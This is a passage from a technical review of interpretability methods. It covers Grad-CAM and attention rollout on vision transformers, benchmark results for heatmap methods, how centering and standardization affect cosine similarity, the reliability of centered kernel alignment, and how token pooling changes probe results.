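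Patch tokens still receive no gradient just before the last MLP, because only attention moves information between tokens, and the final attention sublayer comes earlier. The usual workaround is to read the tokens after the last layer's first LayerNorm, just before they enter that sublayer. Transformers without a class token, such as Swin, average their final tokens, so the tokens from their last layer do receive a gradient.

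The pytorch_grad_cam recipe for vision transformers reads the output of the second-to-last layer. These are the same vectors, taken before the LayerNorm instead of after it. At this point, the patches can affect the class score only through the LayerNorm, because their skip connections lead to the final patch tokens, which the classifier ignores. Gradient × input scores add up to almost zero across a LayerNorm, so the products of activations and gradients cancel almost exactly for every patch.

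HiResCAM would produce only rounding error on patch tokens read before the LayerNorm. Grad-CAM still produces a heatmap there, but only because it replaces each patch's own gradient with the average over all patches, so the heatmap comes entirely from the difference between those two gradients. Reading the tokens after the LayerNorm avoids this problem.

### More than a hundred possible heatmaps

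*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in a transformer layer where a researcher could read the values for Grad-CAM, including the attention weights and the MLP output. The channel weights can come from either the patch tokens' average gradient or the class token's gradient. Together, these options give 144 heatmaps for one image and one class over the 12 layers of a ViT-B/16, and plain attention adds 12 more.

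On a photograph of a terrier, some heatmaps covered the dog, others covered its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible heatmaps than the last layer, where weighting by the patches' own gradients left some nearly blank. Weighting by the class token's gradient can fill in the last layer's heatmaps, but they then show how the classifier would respond to patch vectors it never receives.

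Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for CNNs, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified adapting the method to transformers or cited earlier work that had done so. A heatmap described only as "Grad-CAM on a ViT" could be any of the 156, and its creators may have picked the one that looked best.

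### Attention rollout

Attention rollout uses no gradients. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed it on language tasks to estimate how much of each input token reaches the later layers. It works like this:

1. Average the attention tables of all heads in a layer to get a single table W.
2. Compute A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is a table in which every token attends only to itself. This stands in for the skip connection.
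3. Multiply the tables of all the layers together. The class token's row then gives a score for each patch.

Suppose patch P attends only to patch Q in the first layer, while Q and the class token attend to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to P. The final attention table would assign all the weight to P. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the class token, 0.25 to P and 0.25 to Q, because half of what P contains after the first layer came from Q.

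Averaging the heads discards differences in how much each one matters. If one head attends to a dog and writes a large vector, while another attends to the grass and writes almost nothing, rollout treats the dog and the grass alike. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to give more weight to the heads that affect the prediction.

Ignoring the value vectors can distort the scores even with a single head. Suppose the class token gives 0.9 of its attention to a patch of sky with a value vector of length 0.1, and 0.1 to a dog's face with one of length 5. The sky adds a vector of length 0.09 and the face adds one of length 0.5, yet for that layer rollout gives the sky a score of 0.45 and the face 0.05. Rollout also assumes that attention and the skip connection always contribute equally, and it leaves out the MLPs, which can amplify or erase information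 a token has gathered through attention.

Rollout doesn't use the gradient of a class score, so it gives the same heatmap for "dog" as for "cat". In *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) adds that a patch can receive a lot of attention and still count against the prediction. Rollout can't show this because attention weights are never negative.

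Rollout still improves on raw attention in some cases. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the final layer's attention and 0.71 for rollout. On DistilBERT, where they compared both with input gradients, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. They warned readers to interpret the scores cautiously because of the simplifying assumptions.

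### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether rankings of heatmap methods carry over from CNNs to transformers. The study ran 13 methods on eight pretrained classifiers, using the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a dataset with exact outlines of the objects. Each method explained the class the network predicted. Rollout and AttnLRP, the relevance method with its own rules for attention, ran only on ViT-B/16. The other networks have no class token for rollout to read, and AttnLRP's software has no rules for their forms of attention.

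In the pointing test, a heatmap scores a hit if its hottest pixel falls inside a rectangle drawn around the object. The mask score is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the object's exact outline. VarGrad, included in the table below for comparison, measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added to the image.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Grad-CAM, mask | Grad-CAM++, mask | VarGrad, mask |
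|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
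| Random heatmap | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's pointing score held up on most transformers but fell below chance on EfficientViT-B2. The EfficientViT models use linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less compute. They have a 7 × 7 feature map, so a missing grid isn't the cause. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information too evenly across the grid. In 20 images, the EfficientViT feature map varied about half as much from place to place as Swin-B's. But both linear-attention networks come from the same family, so something else they share could be the cause.

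Nishankar and colleagues also compared how the methods ranked on each pair of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. Part of this disagreement may be noise. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so small differences in score decide much of the ranking. The true agreement is probably somewhat higher than 0.35, though changes such as Grad-CAM's fall on EfficientViT-B2 are too large to dismiss as noise.

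They did not match the networks' sizes, which range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, or their training, and they ran each random method with only one seed. They therefore draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures, not their exact size. They also used one standard layer per network, so a different layer might have fixed some of the heatmaps.

### Why Grad-CAM++ fails on ViT-B/16

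Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted average. Each position's weight is a fraction built from second and third derivatives of the class score. If the denominator is close to zero, the weight becomes very large, and a tiny change in the image can move the heatmap's peak.

Nishankar and colleagues measured this instability by making small changes to the image. The Grad-CAM++ heatmap changed by an average of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. A rerun on 100 images gave a median of 2.03 on ViT-B/16 and a maximum of 523, so a few images account for most of the average. On MaxViT-S, 78 of the 100 heatmaps were constant. The software also makes a large difference, since plain Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on ViT-B/16 in the rerun and 1.94 in the main experiment.

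They attribute the failures to attention that connects every position to every other, and note that Grad-CAM++ is stable on Swin-B, where attention works within small windows. But Swin-B's stability may instead come from where they read the network. On Swin-B they read the final feature map, which comes after all the attention layers, so only averaging and a linear classifier separate it from the class score. On ViT-B/16 they had to read the tokens before the last attention sublayer. They also read MaxViT-S after its last attention layer, so its failures need some other explanation, such as a nonlinear step in the classifier.

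### What the localization scores leave out

The rectangles in the pointing test cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point landed inside one 61% of the time. A method that always marked the middle of the image would probably do even better, because the objects tend to be near the center. The test also uses only the hottest pixel in the heatmap.

The mask score has a much lower floor. Where Grad-CAM's pointing score was perfect, its mask scores were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, so 40% to 49% of the heat lay outside the object. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent lead was largely an artifact of the pointing test. VarGrad's mask score equals or beats Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks.

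The two scores use differently shaped targets, but one also uses only the hottest pixel while the other uses the whole heatmap, so the fall from 1.00 to 0.51 doesn't measure the effect of the exact outline alone. Grad-CAM also starts from a coarse grid on most of these networks. With 7 × 7 positions, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so some heat will spill over the object's edge even when the method locates the object correctly.

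Grad-CAM++ also looks different when judged by its mask score. On ViT-B/16 its pointing score is below chance, but 0.44 of its heat falls on the object, more than for any of the four gradient methods with a mask score. Most of the heatmap is in a reasonable place, even though the hottest pixel often isn't. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2 is better supported, because it does badly on both scores.

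### Absolute values and rescaling

Before scoring, Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every heatmap and rescaled it to range from 0 to 1 so they could compare methods whose scores have different signs and sizes. Taking the absolute value removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class, and rescaling removes the heatmap's overall strength.

Taking absolute values and rescaling shouldn't change the pointing results for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, because their heatmaps are already non-negative and rescaling doesn't move the hottest pixel. Methods with signed scores are more likely to be affected. Suppose one gives +5 to a dog and −6 to a cat when explaining the class "dog". The signed heatmap peaks on the dog, but after taking absolute values it peaks on the cat, which counts as a miss. This could lower the scores of methods such as integrated gradients and AttnLRP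 and could change the rankings behind the 0.35 correlation.

Subtracting the lowest value can also raise a mask score. Suppose an object fills 18% of the image, with a heat of 3 inside it and 2 everywhere else. About 25% of the heat falls on the object. After rescaling, the values are 1 and 0, so all of the heat falls on the object. The effect is probably small for Grad-CAM, because its ReLU usually leaves some zeros already. It would be larger for a nearly flat heatmap such as rollout's, but the benchmark has no mask score for rollout.

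Rescaling could make heatmaps seem more stable by hiding a change that makes the whole heatmap stronger or weaker, or less stable by magnifying small fluctuations in a nearly flat one. A heatmap that barely depends on the image will be stable whether or not it is informative. Rollout had the best stability score on ViT-B/16, 0.090, but its pointing score was 0.64, close to chance.

Losing the sign most directly affects the benchmark's faithfulness test, which hides random sets of pixels and correlates the change in the output with the sum of their scores. Hiding evidence against a class should raise the output, but with absolute values the scores predict a fall. All the average correlations were between −0.072 and 0.085. Lost signs can't fully explain these low correlations, because Grad-CAM's was also near zero. Each set contained only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, which may be too few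 to affect the output much.

Nishankar and colleagues call these correlations noise, partly because they are smaller than the typical spread between single images, about 0.23. But the standard error of an average over 1,000 images is only about 0.007, so some of the average correlations probably do differ from zero. They are still tiny, and no method was consistently better than the others across the networks (p = 0.57).

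Rescaling each image separately also makes heatmaps harder to compare across images. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested this on heatmaps that show where a concept appears. On images without the concept, one setting that used shared limits for all images gave an average activation of 0.0001. Rescaling each image separately raised the average to 0.44, because even a nearly empty heatmap is stretched until its highest value is 1.

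*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) divides by the largest absolute value, which keeps the signs and leaves zero at zero but removes overall strength. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared heatmaps with and without their signs, which shows whether a result depends on keeping them.

### Other evaluations of transformer heatmaps

*HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and also found that Grad-CAM fails on linear attention and that faithfulness correlation can't be distinguished from noise. It used different criteria, including whether the scores add up to the output, and found that only its own new method met them on every transformer family, a result that other groups should check.

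Faithfulness correlation may work better with other settings. Nishankar and colleagues limit their negative finding to the default set size and 20 sets per image. Šula used the metric to compare a standard transformer method with a modified version, and the modification improved the correlation by 9.7% to 43.0%, depending on the data. The improvement was statistically significant on at least one dataset.

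Rollout is harder to judge. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) treats it as reflecting how a transformer routes information more closely than gradient-based methods do, but rollout's pointing score on ViT-B/16 was close to chance.

The two don't necessarily conflict, because a pointing test measures whether a heatmap finds the object, not whether it shows what the network uses. If a network recognizes a boat partly from the water, an accurate heatmap should highlight some of the water, and a pointing test could penalize it for that. Removal tests, which hide parts of the image in order of their scores, come closer to measuring what the network uses. But Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that these tests use only the order of the scores, so a heatmap's appearance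 can change completely without affecting its result.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) found rollout weaker than the alternatives. It removed patches in both orders and scored each method by the gap between the two results, so higher is better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34 and BiCAM, a method that keeps both positive and negative evidence, 0.38. On a two-class test using VOC photographs, rollout scored only 0.15, while LRP scored 0.40 and BiCAM 0.46. Rollout can't tell classes apart, which could explain why it did so much worse than the others on this test.

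Even among plain vision transformers, the ranking of methods can differ from model to model. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz et al., 2024) tested ALTI-Rollout, which applies a ReLU to each layer's scores before multiplying the layers together. On ViT Base, almost all the final scores were zero and the method did worse than random scores, but it was competitive on a larger model, EVA Large. Random scores did surprisingly well when the test added patches to an empty image, because the transformers could recognize an object from almost any selection of patches. Random scores did poorly when the test removed patches, so a method that does well only when patches are added may be no better than chance.

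## Centering and scaling before comparing representations

Clipping, freezing and rescaling can all mislead researchers by removing something a model uses, but skipping preprocessing can also mislead them when they compare a model's internal vectors. A transformer's vectors often share a large component, or have one coordinate far bigger than the rest, and standard similarity measures then depend almost entirely on that component or coordinate.

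### How a shared component swamps cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖·‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (1, 0, 30) and (−1, 0, 30), the products of matching entries sum to −1 + 0 + 900 = 899 and the product of the lengths is 901, so the similarity is 0.998. Subtracting the shared part, (0, 0, 30), leaves (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), whose similarity is −1.

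Centering removes the shared part by subtracting each coordinate's average over many tokens. LayerNorm would leave the similarity at 0.998, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates within a single token's vector.

Nanda (2023) reports in *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* that the average similarity between token embeddings is above 0.9 in the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo language model, as if almost every word in the vocabulary meant the same thing. In GPT-2 Small, the average is closer to 0.3.

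The average similarity between GPT-Neo's embeddings is 0.93 because they share a constant offset. Their mean is a very long vector, and a typical embedding has a similarity of about 0.95 with it, so two embeddings with nothing else in common would have a similarity of about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. Subtracting the mean reduces the average similarity to 0.002.

The offset affects other tools too. Arora, another interpretability researcher, used dot products to compare each token's embedding with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. The best match in GPT-2 is nearly always the token itself, but in GPT-Neo it is always the token with the longest embedding, because all the embeddings point in such similar directions.

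Arora thought the offset looked inefficient because later layers have to work around it. Nanda replied, in effect, that they can do this easily by learning a bias that cancels the offset, and guessed that the offset helps control LayerNorm's scale. If so, subtracting it from a copy of the embeddings makes sense for comparing tokens, but deleting it from the model would change what LayerNorm divides by.

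Subtracting a single mean isn't always enough. A comment under the puzzle describes 2021 work by Cai and colleagues, who found that GPT-2's residual-stream vectors form two clusters. The average similarity fell to nearly zero once they centered each cluster separately.

### The narrow cone

In 2019, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of words and reported that the vectors language models compute for words in context lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2's final layer, the vectors for almost any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1. Random words were almost as similar as two occurrences of the same word, which made it look as though the later layers no longer encoded which word they were processing.

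Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split each similarity into one contribution per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖·‖v‖). In the three-number example above, the third coordinate contributes 0.999 and the first −0.001. They applied this split to 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia, in four transformers whose representations have 768 coordinates each. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

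They also removed the largest contributors and recalculated the similarities. The last two columns below give the share of the variance in the original similarities that the new ones explain.

| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Explained without top one | Explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
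| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% | 99% | 95% |

Timkey and van Schijndel call these rogue dimensions. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

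The last two columns matter because a large coordinate isn't always a problem for ranking. If it had the same value on every token, it would raise all the similarities and barely change which pairs looked most alike. In BERT's layer 11, though, removing a single coordinate changes the ranking almost completely. (The published figures for removing three and five coordinates are identical for every transformer, so one set may be a copying error.)

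Ethayarajh's measurement is correct, and Timkey and van Schijndel found the same crowding in RoBERTa and XLNet, which Ethayarajh hadn't tested. But the broader conclusion doesn't hold, because the cone lies along a few dimensions and most of the space isn't crowded. Without the five dimensions that contributed most to it, the average similarity never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of the four models, and occurrences of the same word were again clearly more alike than random words.

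### What standardization corrects

Standardization centers each coordinate and then divides it by its standard deviation over a collection of text:

z = (x − μ)/σ

Standardization gives every coordinate a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this improved the models' similarities by comparing them with people's ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardization brought the similarities closer to the ratings in every layer except the early layers of BERT.

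Standardization also overturned an earlier conclusion. Previous studies had found that similarities from the last layers barely matched human judgments, and some researchers inferred that those layers specialize in predicting words at the expense of meaning. After standardization, the last layers matched the judgments about as well as the middle ones, and sometimes better. The last layers had contained the information all along, but a few coordinates had obscured it in the similarity scores.

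Centering alone did not fix the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their rogue dimensions vary a lot from token to token. Another method subtracts the mean and removes the top principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. With seven components removed, it failed on the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better on RoBERTa, but GPT-2 did not improve much however many were removed.

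Sometimes standardization changes little. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested how models represent compounds such as "eager beaver" by replacing the compound with a synonym such as "hardworking person" and measuring the similarity between the two sentences. In short English sentences with little context, BERT's average similarity was 0.927 for synonyms, only slightly higher than the 0.924 for random replacements.

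He, Garcia and colleagues then standardized the vectors and correlated the new synonym similarities with the old ones. The rank correlations ranged from 0.650, for Llama 2 on the same kind of sentence, to 0.991, for a multilingual sentence model. Most were above 0.85, so they left further analysis for later.

Those correlations compare two sets of model scores, so they show that standardization rarely changed the ranking much, but they don't show whether either ranking was right. The sentences in each pair differed only in the compound, so rogue dimensions that respond to punctuation and position would have nearly the same values in both. This may be why the rankings changed so much less than they did for random token pairs. The paper is also unclear about whether it standardized only the top three rogue dimensions, as its conclusion describes, or every coordinate, as its appendix describes.

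### What standardization can erase

Standardization gives every coordinate equal importance, including those that hardly vary. Suppose two coordinates both average zero, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.01. The vectors (5, 0.01) and (5, −0.01) have a cosine similarity above 0.9999. Standardization turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose similarity is 0. If the second coordinate was noise, it now counts as much as the signal. But it might not be noise, since a later layer could multiply it by a large weight, and the standardization formula doesn't include those weights.

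Centering and scaling can also shrink a coordinate that the model needs. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, called rogue dimensions, had almost no effect. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on similarity and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT. Across the layers they tested, zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

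Even the near-zero results don't capture the rogue dimension's full effect. Each coordinate was zeroed by setting its LayerNorm gain and bias to zero, which happens after LayerNorm has divided by the standard deviation, so the rogue dimension was still shrinking all the other coordinates.

In another 2021 paper, Kovaleva and colleagues describe outlier dimensions that "disrupt transformers" and attribute much of their effect on performance to LayerNorm's scaling factors. Others have linked the origin of such dimensions to word frequency (Biś and colleagues), position embeddings (Luo and colleagues) and, more tentatively, the Adam optimizer (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah). Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond especially strongly to full stops and to the first token in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared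 with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. These explanations could all be partly right. First tokens also tend to have high norms, and high-norm tokens need separate treatment.

Whether to standardize therefore depends on the question. A coordinate that mostly marks full stops is a nuisance for comparing word meanings, but it may be the most important one for studying how a model tracks position, and standardization would give it no more weight than any of the other 767. Reporting results with and without standardization takes little extra work, and the difference can matter, as it did in Dam and Gopalakrishnan's study of cancellation between layers.

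### Centered kernel alignment

Cosine similarity can't compare two layers of different widths, or two networks whose coordinates have different meanings. The usual tool for this is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relations between inputs instead of the vectors themselves. Run n images through both layers, and let X and Y hold one row per image. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are n × n tables containing the dot product of every pair of images. CKA centers both tables and measures their agreement:

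HSIC(K, L) = trace(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K)·HSIC(L, L))

The matrix H subtracts the mean over the images. The result runs from 0 to 1.

An example with two layers of one neuron each shows why centering matters. On four images, the first neuron gives 101, 99, 101 and 99, and the second gives 101, 101, 99 and 99. Without centering, the score would be 0.9998, because every dot product is close to 10,000. After centering, the values are (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. *The Confidence Score* (2026) gives this sensitivity to the mean as the reason for adding centering to the older, uncentered measure.

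Rotating a layer's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA, but *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that rescaling coordinates separately or duplicating some of them does. CKA's centering would remove an offset like GPT-Neo's, but not a rogue dimension that varies from input to input.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited," which introduced CKA to deep learning, explains why the measure does not ignore all invertible linear changes. When layers have at least as many neurons as there are images, such a change can generally turn any arrangement of the images into any other, so a measure that ignored all such changes would give every pair of layers the same score.

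CKA scores also depend on how they are calculated. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the standard estimate drifts toward 1, even for unrelated data, when a layer has far more values than there are inputs. This can happen in practice, since an early ResNet layer has 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 values per image. A debiased version corrects the problem. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that variants of CKA give different scores on the same data. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes replacing the ratio with a distance, partly because CKA's limit can depend on whether the number of inputs or the number of neurons grows first.

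### How a few images can decide the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when two sets of vectors are identical except that some points have moved. They take a centered set of vectors, leave a fraction ρ of them in place and push the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

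ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √D

where m is the mean of the points left in place, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points, and D estimates how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. Because CKA centers the data, pushing all but one point to the left is the same as pushing that one point to the right. With 10,000 images, one outlier of average original length and D = 10, CKA falls to about 0.0003, although 9,999 images haven't moved relative to one another.

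Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10. Moving one image's vector far enough drove CKA close to zero. Moving a whole class of vectors had the same effect at a much shorter distance, even though a single linear classifier could still label both the original and moved vectors with more than 90% accuracy. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports a similar drop in CKA after altering 2% of the data. Two older measures, SVCCA and PWCCA, declined less.

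An outlier in both layers has the opposite effect. If we add a fifth image to the two-neuron example and both neurons output 200 for it, CKA rises from 0 to 0.999, although the neurons are still unrelated on the other four images.

This happens in trained networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found that very wide or deep CNNs contain long blocks of layers with nearly identical representations, and linked the blocks to one principal component that the layers pass along. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) found that this component differs greatly between networks trained from different random starting points. It also traced the blocks to a few dominant images that share simple statistics, and eliminated the blocks with a targeted change to training.

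### Are the layers of a vision transformer really so alike?

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within four vision transformers and two ResNets. The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, with low similarity between early and late ones. In the vision transformers, similarity was high almost throughout. A few dominant images may have produced this high similarity, as they did in the large CNNs. Two of the researchers, Raghu and Kornblith, also worked on the paper that identified the dominant images in the CNNs, published the following year.

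Raghu and colleagues used a debiased estimate, so the large number of values per image probably doesn't explain the result. They computed CKA in batches of 1,024 images, and smaller batches made no noticeable difference. That check doesn't rule out an effect from dominant images, because any batch that contains one can still weigh heavily in the average.

Raghu and colleagues' best evidence comes from removing skip connections. They trained vision transformers without skip connections in one block, and the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Removing them from a middle block lowered performance by 4%. The loss of resemblance fits the architecture, since neighbouring layers should look alike if the updates to the residual stream are small. They also found that the ratio of the length of the vector carried by the skip connection to the length of the update was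 much higher in the vision transformer than in a ResNet-50.

Neither experiment settles the question. A skip connection would carry a dominant image's unusual vector forward, so removing the connection would lower CKA in either case. The length ratio has a similar weakness, since one huge coordinate in the residual stream would raise it.

Davari and colleagues raised a different objection by retraining the small CNN to produce whatever CKA heatmap they chose while keeping its outputs close to the original's. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers similar, and 85.4% after they made them all dissimilar. They also produced heatmaps shaped like a goblin and a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy. In the network with similar layers, they found that training had pushed part of one class far from the other images. They reported similar results for vision transformers.

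Davari and colleagues describe high similarity between early and late layers of an accurate CNN as contradicting Raghu and colleagues. That goes too far, because Raghu and colleagues described networks after ordinary training, and a deliberately altered network is poor grounds for conclusions about those. The experiment does show that a CKA heatmap is weak evidence about how a network solves its task. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on earlier work, and that many applications may never encounter the problematic changes.

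No one appears to have recalculated the 2021 heatmaps without the most influential images, or after standardizing each coordinate. Until someone does, it is safe to conclude only that vision transformer layers have higher CKA with one another than ResNet layers do, and that skip connections are a large part of the reason. The stronger claim that the layers contain much the same features needs other evidence. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) followed individual features across layers and training and found that CKA captured the general trend but missed how differently the features developed. It also warns that two layers can have high CKA and still encode different features.

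## Pooling tokens and leaving tokens out

CKA and cosine similarity both need one vector per input, but a transformer produces one vector per token. Researchers therefore pool the tokens or keep only one. They often also leave out a few tokens with extreme values. These choices can change which inputs look alike and which features seem important.

### Mean, maximum, last token and class token

Mean pooling averages each coordinate over all tokens, and max pooling keeps each coordinate's highest value. The two can rank features in opposite orders. In an image with 196 patches, a feature that detects a small bird might be 50 on one patch and 0 elsewhere, which gives it a mean of 50/196, or about 0.26. A feature that detects haze might be 0.3 on every patch, which gives it a mean of 0.3. Mean pooling would then rank haze slightly above the bird, while max pooling would rank the bird far above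 haze, at 50 to 0.3.

Max pooling works badly on signed values. A feature at −50 on one patch and 0 elsewhere has a maximum of 0, so max pooling discards it. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. The maximum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose maximum has a length of 1. The mean has a length of 0.71 either way. Max pooling therefore makes more sense for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which are usually non-negative and have separate meanings, than for raw coordinates of the residual stream.

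Researchers can also use the model's own pooling by taking a single token that can attend to the whole input, such as a vision transformer's class token or a GPT-type model's last token. That token contains information about the other tokens only if attention has moved it there by the chosen layer. For example, the class token is identical for every image before the first attention sublayer.

A probe can also learn how to pool tokens. The attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) learns a query vector that scores every token. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and a linear classifier takes the weighted average of the tokens as input. Equal weights would make this the same as mean pooling, while putting all the weight on one token would select that token.

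### Comparing a ResNet's average with a class token

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared the averaged channels of ResNets with the class tokens of vision transformers. To see whether one model shared another's concept, they used linear regression on the first model's vectors to predict the concept's strength on image crops. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

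This comparison is reasonable in the last layer, because the two classifiers take these vectors as input. A high score means that one classifier's input contains enough information to predict a concept in the other's. It doesn't show that the networks compute the concept the same way or keep it in the same place.

Low scores are easier to misread. One ResNet-50 concept responded to hands lifting a barbell, and a small vision transformer's class token predicted it poorly. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the transformer has no such feature, but its patch tokens, which were left out of the regression, might have one. The result supports only the narrower claim that a linear model can't recover the concept well from the class token.

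The mismatch probably matters more in earlier layers, where the class token contains less information from the patches while the ResNet average already covers the whole grid. It doesn't affect comparisons between two vision transformers, since both use the class token. For example, the self-supervised models DINO and MAE had an average similarity of 0.80 after fine-tuning on bird photographs, against 0.89 for two DINO models fine-tuned with different random seeds. Repeating the ResNet comparison with averaged patch tokens would show how much of the gap in that comparison comes from pooling.

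### Changing the pooling while keeping the model

Pooling can decide which of two methods wins. Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes that read SAE features with baseline probes that read the activations directly. When the SAE probes used only the last token, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Once the baselines could pool tokens with attention, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, so much of their apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens.

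No single pooling method works best everywhere. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), using the last token was best for detecting environmental content in company-related text, while max pooling was best for social and governance content. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that averaging over tokens was substantially worse than using the last one. The averaging method also rescaled every token's vector to length one, which may explain part of the difference.

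A probe fitted with one kind of pooling may also fail with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits directions at the last token, applies them to every token, and keeps the highest score. In every case, this did worse than reading the last token alone. The paper notes that this shows poor transfer from the last token to the others, and that a direction fitted on all tokens might have done better.

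The choice of pooling method can even affect conclusions about training. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) compares a text encoder trained to fill in masked words with a hybrid that has an additional training objective. The paper uses a gap between probes as evidence that the hybrid favours meaning over exact wording. Across several datasets and pooling methods, the gap was positive only once (+0.031, with max pooling on a paraphrase test), which is weak support for that claim.

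### Pooling before a sparse autoencoder

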